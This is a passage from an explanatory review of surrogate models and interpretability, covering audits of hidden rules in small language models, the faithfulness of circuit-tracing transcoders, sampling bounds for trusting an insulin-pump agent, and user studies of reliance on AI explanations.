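The auditor could receive the model's own explanation, which the researchers drew out by starting its answer with "yes, because" or "no, because". Or it could receive one of six kinds of internal evidence:

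- **Gradients** measure how much a tiny change in a field's internal representation would shift the model between yes and no.
- **RelP** (relevance patching) also traces the decision back to the fields, using a modified gradient calculation.
- **The logit lens** converts the model's state at each layer into the words it would favour if it stopped there.
- **Token similarity** compares the internal state with the representations of the input words.
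- **Sparse autoencoders** split the internal activity into many features, each with an automatically written label.
- **Circuit tracing** follows the influence of such features on one another through the layers.

The single-depth columns cover models that gave no reason, and the last three columns average over all depths. All figures are percentages.

| Auditor's evidence | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 | No reason | True reason | False reason |
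|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten cases only | 94.4 | 83.9 | 64.5 | 57.2 | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| + model's explanation | 97.0 | 87.1 | 64.2 | 57.3 | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| + RelP | 96.6 | 90.4 | 70.9 | 60.8 | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| + gradients | 96.6 | 87.7 | 68.5 | 58.6 | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| + logit lens | 94.6 | 82.8 | 64.6 | 56.6 | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| + token similarity | 94.9 | 81.1 | 63.7 | 58.6 | 74.6 | 73.5 | 75.1 |
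| + sparse autoencoder | 94.1 | 81.3 | 65.9 | 58.0 | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| + circuit tracing | 92.3 | 79.2 | 65.0 | 57.2 | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

A true explanation raised the auditor's score by almost nine points, more than any internal evidence did. A false one lowered it by about two points, which is within the margin of error. RelP added between 3.7 and 6.4 points, and gradients added just under three, regardless of which kind of explanation the model had learned to give. The other four methods made little or no difference.

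A program that searched for decision trees consistent with the ten cases, and combined their votes, scored between 76% and 79% without using the model's internals, which makes the internal evidence look less impressive. But its design relied on the fact that the rule was a tree, which an auditor of a real system wouldn't know.

Deeper rules were hard to recover with any of these methods. A tree of depth four has 16 leaves, so with ten cases at least six leaves have no example. Internal evidence helped most when there were the fewest cases. With three cases instead of ten, RelP's advantage over the cases alone was about ten points.

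Zhong and colleagues also checked whether the auditor had named the right fields. Their measure, F1, is 100% if the auditor names every field that matters and no others. At depth four, RelP raised F1 from 34.0% to 56.7% but raised the score for predicting decisions only from 57.2% to 60.8%. An auditor who knows which fields matter still needs the thresholds to predict a decision, and a tree of this depth contains 15 questions. A simple program that copied the decision from the most similar of the ten cases scored 59.0% for predicting decisions at depth four without identifying any fields. Two auditors can therefore predict a model about equally well even if only one of them has a good idea of what its decisions depend on.

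A further analysis of the car-buying models suggests why most of the internal evidence didn't help. Whether a field was part of the hidden rule explained an extra 56% of the variation in RelP's scores, but only about 2% for the logit lens. The logit lens scores depended mainly on which field was being scored. They showed what the model was representing, not necessarily what it was using to decide. Zhong and colleagues also had an AI system spend about 25 hours trying 78 ways to improve the auditor. These attempts gained only one or two points over RelP, mostly within the margin of error.

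Zhong and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The rules are artificial, the fields have explicit labels and the models are small, whereas the features that matter in a real system may not appear in the input at all. The scores also depend on how well GPT-5.1 used the evidence. The auditor had to work from random cases. Choosing the cases would let it change one field at a time, as in the brake-light test, and they name this kind of adaptive questioning as a next step. They argue that the poor results are still worrying because auditing a real system should be harder.

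### Imitating the steps as well as the output

Most surrogates imitate only a black box's outputs. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built models that also imitate a language model's intermediate steps. In each layer of a language model, an attention mechanism moves information between words, and a block of artificial neurons called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes it. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret.

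The researchers, who work at the AI company Anthropic, replaced the MLPs with a "cross-layer transcoder". It contains millions of units called features, of which only about a hundred are active at any word. Many of them have a recognisable meaning, such as "the word *digital*". Training minimises

Σ ‖ŷₗ − yₗ‖² + a penalty for active features

where yₗ is the output of the original MLP in layer l and ŷₗ is the transcoder's version of it. The result is a replacement model, which people use as a surrogate despite its name. From it, the researchers draw graphs that show which features influence which others on the way to an answer. For 36 + 59, the graph shows one path that estimates the rough size of the sum and another that works out its last digit. The two combine to give 95.

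Matching outputs is only a weak test of such a graph. The largest replacement for an 18-layer model chose the same next word as the original in half of the test cases, which excluded words the original could easily predict. To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore add the remaining errors back in as constants and hold the attention patterns fixed. The corrected model matches the original's output exactly because they built it to, so the match is no evidence that the two work alike.

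The researchers instead change a feature inside the original network and check whether the effects match the graph's predictions. When they suppressed the features for the 6 in 36 + 59, the answer changed from 95 to 98. This fits the graph, because the last digit is now that of 9 + 9 and the rough size is the same. When they suppressed the features for the 9, the answer was 91, although by the same reasoning it should have been 92.

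Ameisen and colleagues also ran broader tests. Over 20 prompts, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the network. They also made the same change in both models and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical directions. But the differences grew considerably over further layers. The graphs are therefore more reliable about a feature's immediate effects than about long chains of effects. The researchers also note that, because of how they make the changes, tests on the network are almost certain to confirm direct links between features, so only the indirect effects are a real test.

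*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) explains why matching each step helps. Many algorithms can sort a list, so a correctly sorted list doesn't show which one a program used. If two programs also have the same contents in memory after every step, they are probably using the same algorithm.

But Olah also built a case in which a transcoder reproduces a single step's output by a different computation. The original network takes a list of numbers and computes the absolute value of each one separately. One training example, with 1 in the first three places and 0 elsewhere, appeared repeatedly. The transcoder developed a feature for that whole example, because training penalised one active feature less than three. Its output was right, but the feature made the first output depend on all three inputs, when in the network it depends only on the first. This is the same problem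 as in the brake-light example, but within a single layer. Olah largely removed it by also penalising differences in how the transcoder and the network respond to small changes in their inputs.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* identifies another failure, using a small logical network whose workings are known. The transcoder can represent a computation with several steps as a sum of one-step shortcuts, which match the network's behaviour but hide the steps it takes.

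Part of what a transcoder learns may also come from its own training rather than from the original network. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, looked for features that recur when training starts from different random numbers. In a transcoder with about 32,000 features, only 9,800 had a close match in a second run, and most of those corresponded to single neurons of the original network. The other features varied more between runs and responded to small changes differently from the original layer. A feature that appears in only one of two equally good replacements is weak evidence of how the network works.

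Newer papers test replacements more strictly. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) compares three ways of running a replacement: with the original's internal state as input to every layer, with the errors of earlier layers included, and with only one layer replaced at a time. A replacement that copied every step exactly should do about equally well in all three. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) swaps some of a model's layers for their imitations. When the researchers left out one part of the training objective, the internal states still looked close to the original's, but the mixed models' outputs became much less accurate.

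A replacement model can closely match the original's outputs but compute them by different steps. Researchers are still tempted to conclude too much from high agreement. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports a replacement that agreed with its original on 98.7% of next words, and uses this figure to rule out the possibility that a certain kind of circuit was missing because the replacement was poor. The figure can't rule that out, because it measures only how well the outputs match.

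Circuit tracing's poor result in Pando doesn't show whether its graphs are faithful, because an accurate graph can still be too long or technical for an auditor to use. Zhong and colleagues also trained their rules into the models by adjusting only the attention mechanism, and circuit tracing doesn't explain why a model attends to one token rather than another. The method may therefore have been unable to find part of each hidden rule.

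### When predicting the agent is enough

One could reply that people often don't need to know why an agent acts. A pedestrian wants to know whether the car will stop, and it makes no difference whether the radar or the camera makes it stop. *How far can observation take us* supports a version of this reply, arguing that a comparison between two models needs to preserve only the differences that matter to the claim at hand. Whether agreement on recorded states is enough therefore depends on the purpose:

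| Purpose | Is agreement on recorded states enough? |
|---|---|
| Forecasting how often the car will brake on the same roads | Yes, while traffic stays similar |
| Noticing that the agent or the traffic has changed | Yes, because mismatches become more frequent |
| Finding a replacement for the agent | It isn't necessary; the replacement needs a high return |
| Predicting what the car will do behind a vehicle with broken lights | No; test states in which the lights and the radar disagree |
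| Checking whether a bail model uses race | No; compare records that differ only in race |
| Repairing a fault inside the network | No; change internal features and observe the effects |

For the first two purposes, a surrogate that uses the wrong feature works as well as one that uses the right feature, as long as the two features stay correlated. It can even give an early warning. When the first vehicles with broken lights appear, the tree's predictions will start to differ from the agent's actions, and the engineer will know to investigate.

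In the table's bail test, a model whose decisions don't change when the auditor varies race may still use postcode as a substitute for it, so the auditor should also vary features correlated with race.

A bolder reply is that an agent's reasons are nothing more than its behaviour over a wider range of situations. Saying that the agent brakes because of the lights just means that it wouldn't have braked without them. A surrogate that matched the agent in every possible state would get all such claims right, even if it computed the action differently. On this view, the tree in the brake-light example failed because the recordings covered too few situations, and the engineer needs to test the agent's behaviour better rather than look inside the network.

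This is convincing for a small set of inputs that an engineer can vary one by one, but less helpful for a system with too many possible inputs to test. *How far can observation take us* shows that the difficulty arises even in a tiny network trained to output 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Several parts of the network, each run on its own, gave the right answer for all four possible inputs. Trying noisy and extreme inputs didn't settle which part best represented the whole. In one version of the network, the part that did better on noisy inputs did worse on extreme ones.

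Evidence from inside the network can make up for some missing tests, as RelP did when Pando's auditor had only three cases. An engineer who wants to edit the network also needs internal evidence, because two networks with identical behaviour may respond differently to the same edit.

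## When an explanation justifies trust in a deployed agent

Bewley describes a surrogate as a companion to the agent, giving people "a reason to trust the black box" while the agent is in use. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) similarly treats interpretability in general as a source of evidence that a system is trustworthy. But the surrogate and the agent are different models, so evidence about the surrogate supports trust in the agent only if something connects them.

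### Trust, trustworthiness and warrant

Suppose an agent controls an insulin pump. Every five minutes it receives the wearer's blood sugar level and chooses one of five doses, one of which is zero. Insulin lowers blood sugar, and a person whose level falls too far can lose consciousness. The wearer therefore expects the pump never to give insulin when the level is below 4 mmol/l (millimoles per litre).

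*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) calls such an expectation a contract. A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep that contract. A person trusts the system if they believe it will keep the contract and they accept the risk that it won't. Someone who sleeps with the pump running trusts it. An engineer who examines the pump in a laboratory takes no such risk, so they can judge whether it is trustworthy without trusting it.

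Trust is warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. Jacovi and colleagues propose testing this by measuring people's trust, making the system better or worse at keeping the contract, and measuring trust again. The more trust changes, the more of it was warranted. In one of their examples, a large budget pays for both an accurate model and an attractive interface. Users who trust the model because of the interface are right to expect accurate answers, but only by luck, since they would trust a bad model with the same interface just as much. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) likewise notes that trust can be appropriate without being warranted.

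A tidy decision tree, like the attractive interface, can make the wearer trust the pump whether or not it is safe. If the engineer would have shown the wearer an equally reassuring tree for a pump that gives overdoses, the tree is no reason to trust the pump. The law students who approved a biased bail model after reading a faithful but misleading explanation were in the same position as the wearer.

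Jacovi and colleagues distinguish two sources of warranted trust. "Intrinsic" trust comes from seeing that a system reasons as it should, and "extrinsic" trust comes from seeing that it behaves well in a sound evaluation. Intrinsic trust requires a person to understand the system's true reasoning and to have some idea of what good reasoning would look like. A wearer who knows nothing about insulin gains no intrinsic trust from even the simplest tree. A diabetes specialist could judge the tree's reasoning, but the agent controls the pump, so the specialist's trust in the agent also depends on tests showing that the tree and the agent behave alike.

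### The inference from surrogate to agent

Suppose the engineer fits a tree to the pump's agent and finds that the tree never gives insulin below 4 mmol/l. Five premises lead from there to trust in the pump:

1. The tree never gives insulin below 4 mmol/l.
2. The agent chooses the same dose as the tree in almost all of the states tested.
3. In service, the agent will meet only the kinds of state that the engineer tested.
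4. The remaining disagreements don't include giving insulin below 4 mmol/l.
5. Never giving insulin below 4 mmol/l matters for the wearer's safety.

If all five are true, the agent will keep this contract, and the wearer has a reason to trust it.

The engineer can establish what the tree does by reading its leaves or by running a proof tool. Mistakes are still possible if the tree is large, or if people read a pruned version of the one the engineer tested. A subtler problem is that the tree tests the sensor's reading, so even a perfect proof would cover only that reading, which may lag several minutes behind the wearer's blood sugar.

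Evidence that the tree agrees with the agent has to come from testing the version in service. If the company retrains the agent overnight, the engineer's earlier tests don't show whether the tree matches the new version. Converting the network exactly into a tree would guarantee agreement, but the company would have to repeat the conversion after each update.

In use, the pump may encounter states that the engineer didn't test. The engineer may have tested it on adults in a clinic, and the company may then sell it to teenagers who play football. The pump may also change how people live, for example if they start skipping meals because they expect it to compensate. To support the premise that states in use resemble the tested ones, the company needs records of who uses the pump and a monitor that flags unfamiliar states.

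The disagreements are a problem because of where they may fall. For a rule about single decisions, it is possible to state a limit:

share of decisions in which the agent breaks the rule ≤ share in which the tree would break it + share in which they disagree

All three shares refer to the states the agent meets. If the tree never breaks the rule, the agent can break it only where it disagrees with the tree. But every disagreement could be a violation, just as all the mismatches of the surrogate that braked for obstacles at night hid the same fault. Supporting this premise requires a list of the disagreements or a separate test of low-sugar states.

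The rule may also be the wrong one. Insulin keeps working for hours, so a pump can give too much when glucose is at 8 mmol/l, stop as soon as it falls below 4, and still leave the wearer unconscious. The pump would be dangerous even though the tree satisfied the rule and the agent matched the tree exactly. Only medical knowledge can show whether a rule matters.

### What 300 matching samples show

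Suppose the engineer draws 300 states independently and at random from those the agent meets in service, and the agent and the tree choose the same dose in all of them. If their true rate of disagreement is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The engineer finds the rate at which that chance is 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

If the interpretable model and the agent agree in all 300 randomly sampled states, the engineer can say with 95% confidence that they disagree in at most about 1% of all states. If the rate were higher, the sample would have had at least a 95% chance of including a disagreement. With no disagreements, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of samples, so a limit of 0.1% requires about 3,000 matching samples. A single disagreement among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

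The samples have to be independent, so each state should come from a different wearer or a different day. Three hundred consecutive decisions would cover only 25 hours for one wearer.

A limit of 1% is also less reassuring than it sounds. The pump makes 288 decisions a day, so the agent could depart from the tree in almost three of them. If blood sugar is below 4 mmol/l in 0.5% of states, the agent could give insulin in every one of those states and still be within the limit.

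The remedy is to draw all 300 samples from low-sugar states. If the agent matches the tree in all of them, it gives insulin in at most about 1% of low-sugar states. That is at most about 0.005% of all decisions, or one every ten weeks. This is a far stronger result from the same number of tests, though whether it is good enough is a medical question.

Both limits hold only for the distribution the engineer sampled. If 5% of the states in service are of a kind missing from the test, such as those during hard exercise, the agent could disagree with the tree in all of them. The overall limit would then be 0.95 × 1% + 5%, or about 6%. If instead the test included every kind of state, but some were up to three times as common in service as in the test, the limit would be 3%.

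The engineer could also have done this test without a tree, by checking the agent's own dose in 300 low-sugar states. This would give the same limit on how often the agent breaks the rule, with fewer assumptions. A surrogate therefore adds little when people already know which rule they want to check.

A surrogate is more useful when nobody knows which rules to check. The tree might show that the dose depends on the time of day, which the engineer would not have thought to test. One test of agreement also covers all of the tree's properties, including those the engineer notices later, because the agent can differ from the tree in at most 1% of states, whichever rule is being checked. An engineer who tested 20 rules separately, each with 95% confidence, would have a considerable chance of being wrong about at least one. Agreement is also easy to check because it only requires comparing two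 doses, while judging whether a dose was right may take a specialist.

### Why finding a flaw can be worth more than reassurance

Suppose the tree instead has a branch that gives extra insulin when blood sugar is rising quickly, even just after exercise, when insulin has a stronger effect. The engineer can put the agent in that situation and see what it does. If the agent doesn't give the extra dose, the engineer has wasted an hour or two. If it does, that one case confirms a real flaw, regardless of how faithful the tree is elsewhere, whereas a reassuring conclusion would need all five premises.

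Finding no flaw is also more reassuring when the surrogate would have been likely to reveal one. Suppose 20% of such agents have a serious flaw, and the engineer tests every suspicion on the agent itself so that there are no false alarms. If surrogates reveal 90% of serious flaws, finding nothing lowers the probability that the agent has one from 20% to about 2%. If they reveal only 10%, the probability falls only to about 18%. Engineers can estimate this detection rate by training agents with known flaws and checking how often surrogates reveal them.

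The best evidence that a method can find flaws is that it has already found some. If a surrogate has exposed two faults in a pump and finds no third, we have more reason to believe there isn't one than if the surrogate had never found any faults. This fits the causal test for warrant, because people's trust depends on a procedure that would have given different results for a worse pump.

Knowing about a flaw can also justify trust in a narrower contract. Jacovi and colleagues describe a classifier that is right only half the time. An explanation shows that it is usually right about some groups of people and wrong about others. The classifier is no more accurate than before, but users now know when to rely on it. Similarly, a wearer who learns that the pump overdoses after exercise can switch it off at the gym and still trust it at night. Jacovi and colleagues also regard warranted distrust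 of a system that can't fulfill its contract as a good outcome.

However, finding one flaw doesn't rule out others. A repair also creates a new agent, so the engineer has to repeat the 300 samples before relying on the old limit.

### Trust based on a track record

On a rival view, trust should depend on how reliably a system works, whether or not anyone can explain it. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, defend this view for computer simulations, which involve far too many steps for a person to check. They build on the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compares such a process to an espresso machine. If the machine reliably makes good coffee, customers who don't know how it works can still expect that the next cup will probably be good.

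Durán and Formanek add that scientists must have reasons for calling a method reliable, and identify four sources of these reasons. The right-hand column shows how each source applies to the pump.

| Source | For a simulation | For the pump |
|---|---|---|
| Verification and validation | Checking the program against its mathematical model, and its results against measurements | Checking the software against its specification, and the doses against wearers' later blood sugar |
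| Robustness analysis | Seeing whether quite different models give the same result | Training several different agents and comparing their doses |
| History of successes and failures | The record of the techniques used to build it | The record of this pump and earlier ones |
| Expert knowledge | Experts' judgement of the assumptions and results | Specialists' judgement of the doses |

They consider expert knowledge rather weak on its own, and consider verification and validation stronger. None of the four requires a surrogate, although a surrogate could help the specialists.

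Medicine provides good evidence for this view. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have long used lithium to stabilise mood though its mechanism remains uncertain. They have also harmed patients by relying on plausible explanations. Surgeons preferred radical mastectomy because they thought removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed they were wrong. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer who took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A developed cancer and died at higher rates than the control group. If a good trial showed that a black-box pump kept people healthier than a readable one, insisting on the readable one would harm patients.

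The main reply is that a track record is weak evidence about new conditions. Goldman's argument covers only similar situations, and Durán and Formanek concede that a method with a good history in one domain may be unreliable in a completely different one. Jacovi and colleagues likewise hold that extrinsic trust requires evaluation cases distributed like those in which people will rely on the system.

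Even a change of purpose can break this condition. One neural network learned from hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and it rated patients with asthma as at lower risk than average. This was correct for the hospitals in the records, because they usually sent such patients straight to intensive care. If a hospital had used the ratings to decide who needed intensive care, it might have denied that care to the patients whose survival depended on it. This danger could be detected from how the network rated patients with asthma, but not from its accuracy on past records.

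A defender of reliability can answer that the hospital should test the network for this new use and restrict it to uses that have passed such tests. That is sound advice, but many changes in use are too minor to justify a new clinical trial, so somebody first has to recognise which ones matter. A surrogate can help by suggesting which inputs the agent depends on. If the pump's doses depend heavily on how fast blood sugar is changing, for example, switching to a sensor with a longer delay calls for a new trial.

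The surrogate can't show that the pump will work with the new sensor, though, because the engineer fitted the surrogate to data from the old one. Its record of matching the agent goes out of date just as the agent's own track record does. The dispute is therefore narrower than it looks, because trusting an agent through a surrogate still depends on how reliably the surrogate has matched it. Measuring the agent's own performance gives more direct evidence when that is easy to do under the right conditions, but a surrogate can help engineers decide what to test next when conditions are changing or failures are rare.

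### An experiment on accuracy and fidelity

Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, ran an experiment that comes close to the causal test for warranted trust. Of the 327 participants, 286 provided valid data. Each participant labelled 15 tweets as offensive or not, then labelled the same tweets again while seeing a classifier's predictions.

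The nine conditions combined three levels of classifier accuracy (97%, 76% or 3% of tweets classified correctly) with three types of explanation (faithful, unfaithful or none). Each explanation highlighted four words in the tweet. Faithful explanations highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier, and unfaithful ones highlighted random words. To check the difference, the researchers gave the classifiers only the highlighted words. The classifiers reproduced at least 97% of their original classifications from the faithful selections and between 72% and 77% from the random ones.

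These are the average scores on a trust questionnaire, where higher means more trust:

| Classifier's accuracy | No explanation | Faithful explanation | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 3% | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

Accuracy affected trust more than explanations did. Even the least trusted version of the most accurate classifier scored at least as high for trust as every version of the other two. Explanations never raised the score, and random highlighting lowered it for the classifier with medium accuracy. Since changing the accuracy changed people's trust, much of that trust was warranted. But the participants could see how good the classifier was because they could judge for themselves whether a tweet was offensive, while someone wearing an insulin pump can't check each dose this way.

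Participants' behavior did not match the trust they reported. Papenmeier and colleagues counted how often participants changed a correct label to match a wrong verdict from the classifier. With the best classifier, they did so in 36% of the possible cases when they saw faithful explanations, 17% when they saw random words and 6% when they saw no explanation. The group that saw no explanation had reported the most trust, yet it was the least likely to adopt the classifier's mistakes. These percentages rest on few cases, because the classifier made at most about one mistake per person and each group had only about 32 people. The researchers say that the measure needs validation.

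Most research has measured trust by asking people how much they trust a system. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) pooled 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.2 between explainability and trust, which suggests that explainability accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust. A good explanation of a bad system should reduce trust, so a higher correlation wouldn't necessarily be better. The five-point trust ratings that Qian and colleagues collected for ReShap also don't show whether people trusted the right model.

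### Whether explanations help people rely on the right advice

More recent studies measure what people do when a system is right and when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines appropriate reliance as telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting accordingly. Over-reliance is accepting incorrect advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. People who blindly follow an accurate system may make good decisions, but they are not relying on it appropriately.

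In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) asked 306 people to decide whether loan applicants were creditworthy. Participants made a decision, saw advice from an AI system that was right 70% of the time, and could then change their minds. Some saw only the advice, while others could also consult five kinds of explanation, including the path through a decision tree, on a dashboard or by chatting with an assistant. The table omits a fourth interface with similar results.

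| | Advice only | Dashboard | Chat with fixed questions | Free chat with a language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final decisions that were correct | 62% | 65% | 67% | 63% |
| Final decisions that matched the advice | 74% | 86% | 89% | 89% |
| Switched to the advice when it was right and they were wrong | 35% | 50% | 60% | 48% |
| Kept their own answer when it was right and the advice was wrong | 57% | 29% | 23% | 11% |

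Explanations made people follow the advice more, even when it was wrong, and the differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. The most fluent interface led people to abandon correct judgements most often. He and colleagues suggest that the explanations gave people an illusion of understanding. We can't tell from the study how much the tree paths contributed, because participants could use all five kinds of explanation.

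A larger share of correct decisions doesn't prove better judgement either. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge used-car prices with advice that was right 75% of the time. Written explanations increased how often people followed correct advice, from 69.9% to 74.6%, but people rejected incorrect advice about as often as they did without them (37.7% compared with 40.0%). Decisions improved slightly because people followed a mostly correct system more often, and the researchers warn against concluding that explanations helped anyone spot errors. In all four groups, people were right between 62% and 67% of the time, so they would have done better by always following the advice.

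In the same experiment, some participants saw two separate assessments of each car, one from its photographs and one from its specifications. Mishra and colleagues chose the cars so that the final advice was equally accurate whether or not these assessments agreed, but people still treated agreement as confirmation. When the assessments agreed, showing them reduced the share of incorrect advice that people rejected from 37.5% to 25.0%. Both assessments came from the same model, so they could share its errors. A surrogate is even less independent, because its makers fit it to agree with the agent. If the tree and the pump choose the same dose, their agreement is evidence that the tree is faithful, but not that the dose is right.

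People can do much better if an explanation directs them to failures. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) studied an agent that collects coloured balls on a grid and should avoid lava. The 280 participants in the analysis corrected the agent's moves over five rounds. After each round, the program proposed a new policy that best matched their corrections. The new policy could be better or worse than the old one. One group received only a notice that the agent had changed. The others watched the old and new policies side by side, either on the grid they had just corrected, on a random grid, or on the grid where the two policies' scores differed most.

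When the new policy was worse on average across 18 grids, people who saw the grid with the largest difference made the right choice 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for those who saw the grid they had just corrected. Both groups were about equally satisfied, so satisfaction would have been a poor guide to which demonstration was better.

At the end of the study, participants chose whether to play for a cash bonus themselves or let their agent play. In the group that saw the largest differences, those who chose the agent had better agents than those who didn't. The other groups showed no such pattern. In that first group, trust therefore varied with the quality of the agent, as warranted trust should. However, participants chose for themselves, and the researchers didn't test this directly by swapping in worse agents.

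Solomon and colleagues showed people the agent's real behaviour, without using a surrogate. They could find the most revealing grid because they had a score for every policy on every grid. For an agent that controls a pump or a car, a surrogate might help find revealing situations by predicting where two versions of the agent will behave most differently. People could then watch the agents themselves in those situations. None of the study's participants were experts and its world was very simple, so it is uncertain how well the result would carry over.

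### Surrogates in safety cases

A company that wants to deploy an agent in a dangerous setting may have to justify the decision in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes a common definition of a safety case as a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is "safe for a given application in a given operating environment". A surrogate could be part of that evidence, in which case the pump's safety case would need to defend each of the five premises and specify which wearers and sensors it covers.

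Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, argue that the people who approve a system must also understand the argument. Their understanding is less certain than it used to be, because developers are under pressure to move quickly and can have AI write the documents. Barrett and colleagues use the philosopher Catherine Elgin's term "felicitous falsehoods" for useful simplifications, and ask for a demonstration that each one is "true enough" for the decision. A tree that ignores exercise might be true enough for approving a pump for hospital patients in bed, but not for athletes.

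Barrett and colleagues also want decision-makers to show that they can explain, reason about, predict, challenge and revise what they claim to understand, and to list what they don't understand. A good test for a surrogate would be to ask the person responsible what the agent will do in a state where the tree is known to be wrong. Someone who answers with the tree's action has confused the tree with the agent. Barrett and colleagues tried their method on a fictional robotics company that wants to use an AI coding agent, but they haven't yet tested real decision-makers. They also report that developers of frontier AI don't currently provide safety cases that customers could build on. Without one, a customer can't easily tell whether a developer's safety argument depends on a simplified model.

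A safety case that relies on a surrogate should state when it expires. Retraining the agent or changing the sensor should end it at once. For slower changes, the company can keep running the tree beside the pump and count disagreements in fresh samples. If the true disagreement rate were still no more than 1%, eight or more disagreements in 300 independent samples would occur only about 1% of the time, so a count that high would be a good reason to withdraw the case. Counting disagreements would not reveal a change that led the agent and the tree into the same mistake, so the company would also have to monitor the wearers' blood sugar.
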